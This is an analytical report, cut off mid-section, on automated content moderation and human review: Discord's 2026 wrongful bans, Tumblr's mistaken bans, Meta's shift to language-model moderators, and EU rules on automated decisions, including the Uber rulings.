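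News coverage can understate or overstate how often firms reverse automation. Firms that restore staff quietly, perhaps under a new job title, go unreported, so there may be more reversals than the public knows about. Firms whose automation works well get less coverage, because an assistant that keeps answering routine questions is rarely news. Klarna became the standard example of a firm regretting automation, although its assistant has taken on more work since 2024.

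Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer-service enquiries, but it kept around 8,500 jobs and retrained many of the staff as interior design advisers. The design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. Ingka would not appear in a count of firms that reversed AI layoffs, because it never made the cuts, but its customers can still talk to people.

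## Discord's bans of 2026, issued before human review

Bringing reviewers back does little good if the software doesn't carry out their decisions. Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts. According to the company, its staff reviewed the accounts and cleared them, but the bans stayed in place.

### What should have happened

Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes two methods. One is hashing, the kind of fingerprint matching that Yelp uses on videos, for which Discord uses tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA. The other is a machine-learning model that estimates how similar two images are and can also find abuse images that nobody has reported before.

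Discord described the next steps in a July 2026 statement on X, which GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes. After a match, the software should automatically pause the account's uploads until a staff member has looked at the image. If the image is harmless, the pause ends. If the reviewer confirms that it is CSAM, Discord bans the account permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that passes such reports to the police.

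| Stage | Intended | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds a match | Uploads pause | Account banned at once |
| Staff find the image harmless | Pause ends | Ban stays in place |
| Staff confirm a violation | Permanent ban and report | Ban already in force |

The bug replaced the pause with a ban and stopped the software from lifting the ban after staff had cleared the account. Either fault alone would have done much less damage, because a ban that ended after review would have been only a harsher pause.

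Discord's count probably covers only the accounts that staff cleared. If the bug treated every match alike, it also banned rule-breakers before anyone had reviewed their accounts, so the number of premature bans may have been well above 8,400.

### How the fault came to light

Discord issued about 8,200 of the bans between May and the start of July, and about 200 more over the weekend of 4–5 July. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, said the users banned that weekend had posted "grid-like images" and the others had posted different harmless images. The grids included chessboards, game textures and Minecraft inventories. Headlines such as PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) therefore attribute far too many of the bans to grids.

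The public controversy began when a user called tallcowyt posted on X that the system was banning people for square grids, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*. In *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, Dellinger (2026) reports one user's claim that a Minecraft screenshot led to a permanent suspension for CSAM.

Discord wrongly banned about 100 accounts a day that weekend, fewer than the roughly 130 to 240 a day before it, depending on when in May the bug began. The weekend probably differed in that the users could see what their images had in common. Someone banned over an unremarkable photograph had no way of knowing that thousands of others were in the same position.

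Discord fixed the bug, apologised, said it had unbanned everyone affected and promised better safeguards. Windows Central reported that X users had attached a note to the statement, disputing that everyone had been unbanned. The statement did not mention compensation. According to TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation*, Discord had given affected users three months of its paid service after an earlier wave of mistaken child-safety bans, which users traced to a server for the game Marvel Rivals.

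If Discord issued the bans at a steady rate and they all lasted until early July, users lost about 140,000 to 260,000 days of access in total. Pausing each user's uploads for one day instead would have added up to about 8,400 days without uploads, and users could still have read and sent messages.

### Why false matches were not the main failure

Many accounts describe the incident as AI misjudging pictures. The OECD incident monitor entry *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) attributes the bans to a system "confusing grid-like images with illegal content". LevelUp's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* says a glitch in AI moderation tools bypassed human review. According to Discord, people did review the images, but only after the ban, and their decision had no effect.

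Similarity matching is bound to produce some false matches. According to PetaPixel, which draws on the British regulator Ofcom, software typically creates a *perceptual hash* by turning an image grey, shrinking it, dividing it into squares and giving each square a value according to whether it is brighter or darker than its neighbours. Shrinking discards most of the detail that distinguishes one picture from another, and the hash of a regular pattern of light and dark squares may differ little from that of an unrelated image.

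The size of the database adds to the problem. Suppose a fingerprint consists of 64 ones and zeros, and two fingerprints match if they differ in at most 5 places. If the digits were random, the chance that two unrelated images match would be

(C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,5)) / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹³

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* digits differ. NCMEC's database held more than 6.3 million fingerprints in 2023. Checked against all of them, about one harmless image in 350,000 would match something. If the operator allowed 8 differences, to catch more heavily edited copies, it would be about one in 570. PhotoDNA uses a different kind of fingerprint, and the digits of real images are not random, so these are not Discord's error rates. They do show how quickly a looser match multiplies false alarms.

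Discord's false matches may not have been especially frequent. More than 90 million people use the platform every day, according to Discord's *Transparency Report* (2026), so 130 to 240 wrongful bans a day amount to about one per 400,000 to 700,000 daily users.

It is unclear which matcher went wrong. *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a forum post by donn, blames a "neural hash collision", meaning that a machine-learning model gave two different images the same fingerprint. AI may have produced the false matches, but Discord did not confirm this. A matcher that made half as many mistakes would still have left about 4,200 people banned after staff had cleared them, because the link between the review and the account failed.

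### Making the reviewer's decision count

The most direct safeguard is to make a ban impossible without a recorded human decision. The software that disables accounts would require a record showing who reviewed which image, when, and with what result. If the record were missing or marked "cleared", the software would reject the ban. The check has to happen at this step because a rule that sends every flag to a reviewer does not stop another part of the system from issuing a ban before the review is finished.

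The same check should apply to Discord's reports to NCMEC, because an accusation that has reached the police is harder to take back than a mistaken ban. Discord filed 518,399 of these reports in the year to March 2026. Nothing in its statement suggests that it reported the cleared users.

An auditor can use recorded decisions to check how long reviewers spent and how often they disagreed with the software, even if the decisions were a formality, as they often seem to have been in Michigan.

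While a case awaits human review, the platform should use measures that are easy to undo. Discord's intended pause on uploads is easy to undo, and it limits the harm if the match is correct. It would not stop someone from sending threatening or grooming messages, so a temporary suspension of the whole account may be justified for some threats. Any such measure should expire after, say, 48 hours unless a person renews it, so that innocent people regain access even if the process for lifting restrictions fails.

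If a pause expires before review because of a backlog, a real offender could resume uploading. For CSAM, it would be better to keep the image hidden and pass an overdue case to a senior reviewer. For spam or mild nudity, letting the pause expire is probably the smaller risk.

Discord also needed an alarm for accounts that stayed banned after staff had cleared them. A separate program could compare the lists of banned and cleared accounts every hour. No account should be on both lists unless it was banned for another reason, so even one unexplained match would justify an investigation. This check could have found the bug in May.

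Ordinary monitoring could easily have missed the mistaken bans. Discord disabled 861,627 accounts for sexualised content involving children in the year to March 2026, or more than 2,000 a day. Even if all the mistaken bans were in that category, they would have raised the daily total by only about 5% to 11%. Checking the reviewers' accuracy would not have exposed the problem either, since they were apparently right to clear these accounts. Engineers could have tested the whole sequence by adding a harmless picture to the match list, uploading it from a test account, clearing the account and checking whether it worked again.

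Finally, appeals must not depend on the system that made the mistake. Discord launched in-app appeals at the end of 2025 and added staff to handle them. In the year to March 2026, it granted 25,774 of 309,305 appeals (8.3%) about sexualised content involving children, or about 70 a day. If half of the wrongly banned users had appealed and won, the daily number of successful appeals would have at least roughly doubled, although the new appeal form had probably already raised it.

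Discord has not said how many of the banned users appealed or what answer they got. Perhaps few appealed, or reviewers rejected their appeals, or reviewers granted them but the bug kept the bans in place. Each of these problems would need a different fix. The company told anyone with remaining problems to reply to its thread on X, but a person accused of sharing child abuse images may not want to discuss it in public.

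An independent appeal route needs a different reviewer, access for people who can't log in, and a way to restore the account without the ordinary unbanning code. A second automated check is a weak substitute. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that this is often all Meta offers.

Outside bodies can also review platforms' decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 24,000 in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Like a reinstatement rate, this figure covers only disputed decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the platforms it covers as Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so the centre could not have helped Discord's users. Even when an outside body sides with the user,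 the platform still needs a working way to restore the account.

### Tumblr's bans and the New York settlement

Tumblr, a blogging platform, had a smaller incident in March 2026, when an automated system mistakenly banned fewer than 200 accounts, according to its owner, Automattic. The Verge (2026) reported that the company apologised, restored the accounts and disabled the system while it worked on improvements. Disabling the system was a sensible precaution, because it could otherwise have banned more people in the same way.

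The bans came a day after Tumblr reversed an unpopular change to reblogging, its way of sharing posts. Some users suspected Tumblr of punishing critics of the change, and others pointed to earlier disputes over its treatment of trans users. Automattic denied that the bans were connected to reblogging and said there was no evidence that trans users were overrepresented among the banned accounts.

That assurance is weak evidence because so few accounts were involved. If 10% of Tumblr's users were trans, an unbiased system that banned 200 accounts would ban about 20 trans users on average, but chance could easily produce any number from 12 to 28. A moderate bias might therefore go undetected. Automattic would also need to know which users were trans, which a platform usually can't tell from its account records.

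Robertson's *Tumblr is settling with NYC's human rights agency* reports that in 2022 Tumblr settled allegations by New York City's Commission on Human Rights that its 2018 ban on adult content had disproportionately affected LGBTQ users. The settlement required Tumblr to review its moderation algorithms and change its appeals process. It does not show that the bans of March 2026 were biased, but it addresses bias in moderation, which the safeguards Discord lacked would not have solved.

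Suppose software wrongly flags 3% of one group's harmless posts and 1% of another's. If reviewers clear 95% of the wrong flags in both groups, the platform removes 0.15% of the first group's harmless posts and 0.05% of the second's. The first group still loses harmless posts at three times the rate of the second, and its posts wait for a reviewer three times as often. Each individual review may look reasonable, so someone has to compare flags across groups to find the difference.

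Appeals on Tumblr change many decisions. In the EU, Automattic approved 3,255 user appeals and rejected 2,960 in the first half of 2025, then approved 3,488 and rejected 3,935 in the second half. Excluding duplicates, users won 52% of appeals in the first half and 47% in the second, although "approved" includes decisions that Tumblr only altered. At Discord, about 10% of the accounts that appealed won a reversal. Tumblr's rate may be higher because it makes more mistakes at first, its reviewers are more generous, or its users appeal only when they have a strong case.

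## Meta's replacement of reviewers with language models

In January 2025 Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech on Facebook and Instagram and to reduce mistakes, in effect admitting it had often removed posts that broke no rules. It began by searching for fewer kinds of violations. In 2026 it started replacing human reviewers with large language models, which it says make fewer errors than people. If Meta is right, this is the strongest current argument that a large platform needs fewer reviewers.

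### Fewer removals after January 2025

Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add corrections to posts, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Meta also focused its automatic detection on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. Removals, including those for hateful conduct and bullying, fell by as much as half, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

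Meta also said it made about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a larger reduction, of more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argues that the first drop came largely from Meta enforcing its rules less.

The arithmetic partly supports this objection. Suppose Meta removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly. If it then removes only 500 with the same accuracy, it makes 100 mistakes, which is the 50% reduction. A 75% reduction would leave 50 mistakes. If removals had still only halved, the share that were wrong would have fallen from 20% to 10%, so accuracy would have improved. Whether that happened depends on how far American removals had fallen by then.

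The change in moderation likely caused Meta to miss more violations, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff". Meta said the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a surge in threats against American lawmakers. Both could be true, because such threats are so small a share of posts that they could multiply without noticeably changing overall prevalence. Political violence was also in the news during this period, so the change in moderation may not have caused the whole increase.

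In January and February 2026, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19 of them, according to Israel National News' *New ADL report reveals*. The ADL chose the items and published the result before a Meta shareholder vote, so 19 in 253 is a poor estimate of how often Instagram acts on valid reports. But Instagram replied to 20 of the reports that it lacked the capacity to review them. This supports Meta's case for automation, since a language model could have read every report.

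### Tens of millions of wrongful removals

Meta first published its global precision in December 2025, when its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. The report added that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. The 0.1% figure sounds much better only because it measures the same mistakes against all posts instead of only removals. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, a total of over 570,000 a day.

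By mid-2026, the share of Instagram's removals that were wrong had fallen from nearly 13% to about 8%. Language models may have contributed to the decline, but Meta's figures combine their removals with those made by older software and by people.

The figures also combine results for very different rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 70% precision. The combined precision would be 91.4%, even though 30% of the removals for violence would be wrong.

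Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the measure as a share of content, so the measure also doesn't show how many disabled accounts had broken no rule. Most of the complaints described below are about accounts.

Meta's prevalence figures have become harder to compare over time. The company credits language models with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from between 0.10% and 0.11% of views in late 2025 to between 0.07% and 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that the next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the new method. Earlier, when Meta changed how it trained the people who label its samples, nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from about 0.065% to 0.10%.

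Over the same half-year, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by about a third, from about 0.155% to 0.205% of views. Meta attributed this to events in the world, which is plausible. But Meta credited its models with the decreases, so it still needs to show how it distinguishes the effects of its models from those of outside events.

### The plan of March 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement during "the next few years". This would include repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing their methods. Meta would also rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture, which had also hired the Trending reviewers in 2014, among those vendors.

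For each change, Meta requires a model to consistently perform better than the company's current methods. Meta adds on its transparency site that this must hold "in all of our tests". The company compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

This is a demanding condition if Meta applies it as written, but it leaves out an important alternative, which is to use the model and reviewers together. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, for example, there were fewer errors when people decided the cases where the AI's confidence was lowest. A model could pass Meta's test even if combining it with reviewers would have led to fewer mistakes than using either alone.

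People will still write the policies, train and check the models, and handle the riskiest decisions, including reports to the police. In its announcement, Meta gives people "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts, a wording that would allow software to reject most of them. On its transparency site, Meta says that people make the final decision, which would require a person to look at every such appeal that reaches a decision.

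The early test results were good:

- Models found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports of accounts impersonating the most frequently imitated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
- Models caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower.
- One system cut views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations by 7%.

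The result for sexual solicitation is the most convincing because it covers both missed violations and wrongful removals. If reviewers correctly remove 1,000 posts and 10% of their removals are wrong, they make about 111 wrongful removals. Models that correctly remove 2,000 posts with 4% of removals wrong would make about 83, even though they catch twice as many violations. The other results provide little evidence about the effect on innocent users, since a system could stop 5,000 scams a day and also block many honest messages.

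Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That could greatly help users whose language few reviewers read. But a system can cover a language without judging posts in it well, and Meta's announcement gives no accuracy figures by language.

### Sparing people the graphic material

Even if models were only as accurate as reviewers, sparing people from viewing graphic posts would be a strong reason to use them. Former moderators in Kenya, employed by Meta through outside firms, have taken the company to court. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, drawing on *The Guardian*, reports that they described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems. They had earned $1.50 an hour watching and judging extremely explicit and violent images.

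RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that Meta took down more than 20 million posts in the second quarter of 2025 under its rule on violent and graphic content alone. Meta caught 97% of them before users saw them, probably with software. If people had to check only one in twenty, they would still see a million disturbing posts every quarter.

Automation reduces the total harm to reviewers but can increase it for those who remain. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each see 100 posts a day, 20 of them graphic. If software takes the easy cases, the platform might keep 100 reviewers who each see 100 posts a day, 60 of them graphic. Total views of graphic posts would fall from 20,000 a day to 6,000, but each remaining reviewer would see three times as many as before. Meta plans to automate repetitive reviews of graphic content in particular, which should reduce this risk as long as the remaining hard cases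 do not all go to a few people.

Reviewers replaced by automation are no longer exposed to harmful material, but they also lose their pay. In February 2026 Meta abruptly ended a contract, which put more than 1,000 Kenyan annotators out of work, according to RMIT. Losing the job does not treat the injuries people already have. A firm that gives reviewers' welfare as a reason for automating could reasonably be expected to pay for their treatment.

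### How much of the work has moved

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2026 that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The change would save Meta billions of dollars a year, though the company disputes that cost is the reason. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says sources linked the change to paying for Meta's huge investments in AI.

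Summaries of the report differ on when Meta's models began handling half of all requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates it to 2025, while heise online says only that it has already happened. The first half of 2026 is more likely, because Meta still described the models as being in tests in December 2025 and wrote in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy them. If so, the models went from early use to half of all requests in a few months, which is hard to reconcile with a careful rollout over several years.

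The half of requests that Meta's models handle is probably less than half of the work, because the models, like customer-service bots, may have started with the quick cases. The figure also leaves out the many decisions that older software already made without a person.

Raising the automated share from 50% to 90% would be a bigger change for reviewers than raising it from zero to 50%. They would decide 10 requests in 100 instead of 50, so Meta would collect 80% fewer human decisions in those areas. Meta trained the models on reviewers' past decisions, including some from appeals. A random sample of a few thousand new human decisions a week might be enough to retrain and check the models, but Meta would have to protect that sample from later cuts.

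Meta also recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. In Pinterest's tests, models differed greatly on the same posts, so good results with Gemini would not show that Muse Spark meets Meta's condition.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

Meta answers criticism of the new system by citing its tests since March, in which the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and caught 10% more violations. The result is believable, since Pinterest found that the best single model roughly matched or beat one trained reviewer. But Infobae (2026) points out that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

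The definition of a mistake matters a great deal. If it covers both kinds of error, models could meet both of Meta's claims and still remove more innocent posts than people do. Suppose 280 of 1,000 posts break a rule:

| | Reviewers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 230 | 253 |
| Missed violations | 50 | 27 |
| False removals | 50 | 60 |
| All mistakes | 100 | 87 |

The models catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes, but they wrongly remove 20% more posts. If Meta counts only wrongful removals as mistakes, the last two figures can't both describe the same set of posts. Meta could resolve this by publishing separate rates for wrongful removals and missed violations.

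Both numbers are relative. If reviewers are wrong about 10 items in 100, models with 13% fewer mistakes are wrong about 8.7. Higher volume can cancel that modest gain. If these rates are shares of removals, reviewers would make 100,000 mistakes in a million removals, while the models would make about as many in 1.15 million removals and 130,500 in 1.5 million. Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* that wrongful removals rise with the amount of enforcement even when precision is stable. Models that work faster and in more languages will probably act on more posts.

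The average error rate can also fall while some users are treated much worse than before. Suppose 90% of posts are in languages in which the models make 20% fewer mistakes than reviewers, and 10% are in languages in which they make 50% more. If reviewers are equally accurate in both groups, the models make 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as reviewers, or 13% fewer overall. These numbers are hypothetical, but Meta's employees say the models have the most trouble with languages other than English.

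### What employees described in November

On 25 November 2026 *The Guardian* published accounts from several anonymous Meta employees. They said some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their members. One said they had tried several times to raise a problem with a team and found that the whole team no longer existed. The employees also said that the models often remove posts that should stay up, and that affected users now find it much harder to reach anyone who can reverse a decision, even if they know someone at the company.

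These employees are good witnesses on staffing and internal contacts, because they would notice if a team had disappeared. They are less able to judge whether the error rate has risen, since an employee who handles problem cases mostly sees mistakes. Some may also fear for their own jobs. If Meta now makes fewer mistakes overall but has fewer people to correct them, that would fit both the employees' accounts and the company's test results.

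According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which summarises the article, the employees also said that even people inside the company find the combination of language models and older algorithms hard to understand. Some thought that relying on AI had helped Meta draw attention away from contested decisions about political content. They did not rule out political motives in the design of the algorithms, but said this was hard to verify. Meta denies treating users differently because of their politics.

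The political cases are also hard to interpret. Meta suspended the account of No Kings, a movement opposed to President Trump, shortly before the American midterm elections. It also restricted or removed Instagram accounts that supported Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, days before the second round of Brazil's election. Meta said most of the account removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) had reported in October that the Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing content connected with No Kings and with the Brazilian election. Meta blamed technical glitches for those removals. A court order, a glitch and a model's misjudgement require different remedies, and users can't tell which one applies unless Meta says so in the notice.

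### Counting the suspended accounts

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Arab48 reports that all 657 were account removals on Meta's platforms. Infobae, citing a more detailed description of the report, says the incidents were on several companies' platforms in 44 countries and that 514 of them were on Meta's. The breakdown makes 514 the more likely figure for Meta.

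The group had counted 210 incidents on Meta in 2025, so 514 in six months is nearly five times the earlier rate, and 657 would be more than six times. The comparison is weak evidence that language models caused the increase. The count depends on how many people know about the group and report to it. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly restricted or removed more than 50 organisations' accounts*, the 210 incidents involved groups working on gender, health and justice, and were up from 81 a year earlier, so the rise began before Meta announced its plan in March. Some of the removals may also have been correct.

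The group's figures on appeals are more useful. Of 296 cases with a reported appeal, only 98 had a documented reply, and it is unclear whether a person wrote any of those replies. Poor handling of appeals isn't new, however. *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (Hamit, 2026) describes a study of 2021 to 2025 by the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University. Nearly half of the 2,828 appeals 7amleh filed for users went unanswered. Meta employed many more reviewers for most of that time, so hiring them back would not by itself guarantee that someone reads an appeal.

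### Appeals that no person seems to read

The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) retells several cases from *The New York Times*. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers, learned in March that Meta had flagged their accounts for fraud. Meta rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and said she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had hijacked them. She sent identity documents and complained to a federal regulator, but Meta acted only after the newspaper contacted it.

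Meta replied that its older tools, not the new models, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. That is a fair answer to the charge that language models made these mistakes, but not to the complaint about appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review them.

The new support assistant is supposed to help such users. It can explain why Meta removed something, show the options for appeal and reset passwords, typically within five seconds. But in May hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, The Next Web reports. Meta can later ban the owner of a stolen account for what the thief posted, as Rodney's case shows. An assistant that can restore access needs stricter identity checks than one that only answers questions.

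Outside review offers little help with account bans. Appeals Centre Europe can't judge whether a ban was right without the relevant content, which Meta provided in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such disputes, according to MyJoyOnline.

EFF's *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (2026) asks for more human review when software flags health information or political expression. EFF found that automated systems had mistaken health education for drug sales. The proposal is narrower than restoring the old workforce, and Meta could carry it out by sending flagged content in those two categories to human reviewers by default.

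### The Oversight Board's first account ban

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanently disabled account. Its decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the ban of an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

Meta's main failure in this case was that it missed a violation. It reviewed the two threats only after the journalist complained to people she knew at the company, and even then it found them only on the second attempt. Someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. Fast software might have caught the threats on the day they appeared, so the case gives Meta reason both to use better models and to keep people whom a threatened user can reach.

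Most of the more than 750 public comments were about the opposite error. Users wrote that Meta had disabled their accounts for reasons they did not understand, often for alleged child exploitation, and had rejected their appeals within moments. The board called these reports anecdotal but noted that they matched the complaints it had received since 2020.

Because the case was a pilot, the board set out principles for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. It wants users to be able to give written reasons for an appeal and to learn what part automation played. It also asks platforms to prioritize human review in edge cases. It says that rerunning the same automated process on the same inputs does not make an appeal effective.

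The last principle is sound, and written reasons would help even if software reads them, because they give it new information. "Edge cases" is harder to put into practice. If software selects only the cases where its confidence is low, it will leave out innocent users it wrongly flags with high confidence, such as someone whose hacked account really did contain illegal images. It would be safer to let every user who appeals a permanent ban reach a person at least once, which is how Meta's transparency site describes its policy.

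The board also found that Instagram has almost no penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which requires more than 1,000 followers. It had restricted this user ten times, including seven times for 30 days, without stopping the abuse. The board suggests a read-only period, which, like Discord's intended pause on uploads, would give a reviewer time to look at the case before a ban.

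### Staffing at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, Meta had shown no sign of bringing reviewers back. Employees said in the November accounts that the company was still shedding both contractors and the full-time staff who handled the most complicated cases. In the spring, it had announced layoffs of about a tenth of its workforce.

Meta said in March that it would strengthen its own global team of specialists in applying the rules. A large enough team could improve decisions on hard cases, but Meta has not said how many people it will hire or how many cases they will review. Hiring them would not reverse the cuts, because they would be a different group from the vendor staff who lost their work.

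## What European law requires of human review

Meta can decide how many reviewers to employ, but in the European Union it cannot leave every decision to software. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions that seriously affect someone. The Digital Services Act gives users a way to complain about moderation, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps. None of these laws requires a person to approve every removal.

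### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A ban that ends a video maker's income would probably qualify, but the deletion of one holiday photo probably would not.

Article 22 lets a firm automate such a decision in three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. So Article 22 requires human involvement in the decision by default, but allows human review to take place on appeal in these two cases.

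Much depends on the word "solely". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, under which human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test on 4 April 2023 in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola. One concerned four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal, whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud.

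Uber said people had made these decisions, and the process it described was fairly careful on paper. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the company told the court that software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the employees to consider facts besides the software's output.

A lower court had accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021). On appeal, the drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human intervention, and Uber had to show what its staff had done.

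Uber could not show real human intervention for three of the four drivers. It did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually, but had not shown that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human intervention plausible enough for the court.

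The ruling depended on the evidence presented, so the Kraków team may have studied each file rather than approving everything it saw. But a firm that keeps no record of what a reviewer examined and why they agreed with the software may be unable to defend even a careful review. The interview is also an imperfect test, because it can take place after the decision has in effect been made, but it at least gives the driver a chance to supply a fact that the software lacks.

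The other two cases were about information. The judges treated several routine processes as automated decisions under Article 22, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and computing fraud scores, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Assigning rides resembles curation more than moderation, because software decides who gets a chance to earn. A video maker who depends on recommendations might argue that a ranking system affects them just as significantly, though the rulings did not address that.

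Drivers subject to such decisions could demand an explanation. Metikoš reports that the firms had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could disclose part of the information, so withholding all of it was neither necessary nor proportionate.

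In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April decision in the deactivation case and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

Metikoš mainly criticizes the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a firm that adds a real but minor human step avoids both the ban on automated decisions and the duty to explain the algorithm, even if the algorithm largely determined the result. The EU's AI Act later added a right to an explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, but its list of those systems does not include ordinary content moderation.

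### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. France's regulator, the CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary or permanent deactivations for low ratings.

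Uber disputes this. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason, so it can't be the total for four years of fraud suspensions and low-rating deactivations.

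The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. The authority says Uber has since stopped the practice.

The decision is less useful than the 2023 ruling for working out how much review is enough, because the authority found no human review. It is more useful on temporary measures. Having a person review an automatic suspension later may not justify it, because a driver suspended for three days still loses three days' income, as does a shop owner who sells through Instagram. Discord's intended pause on uploads is much easier to defend, since most users would lose little by it.

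### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a debt. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The agency gave her the score and a general description of its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

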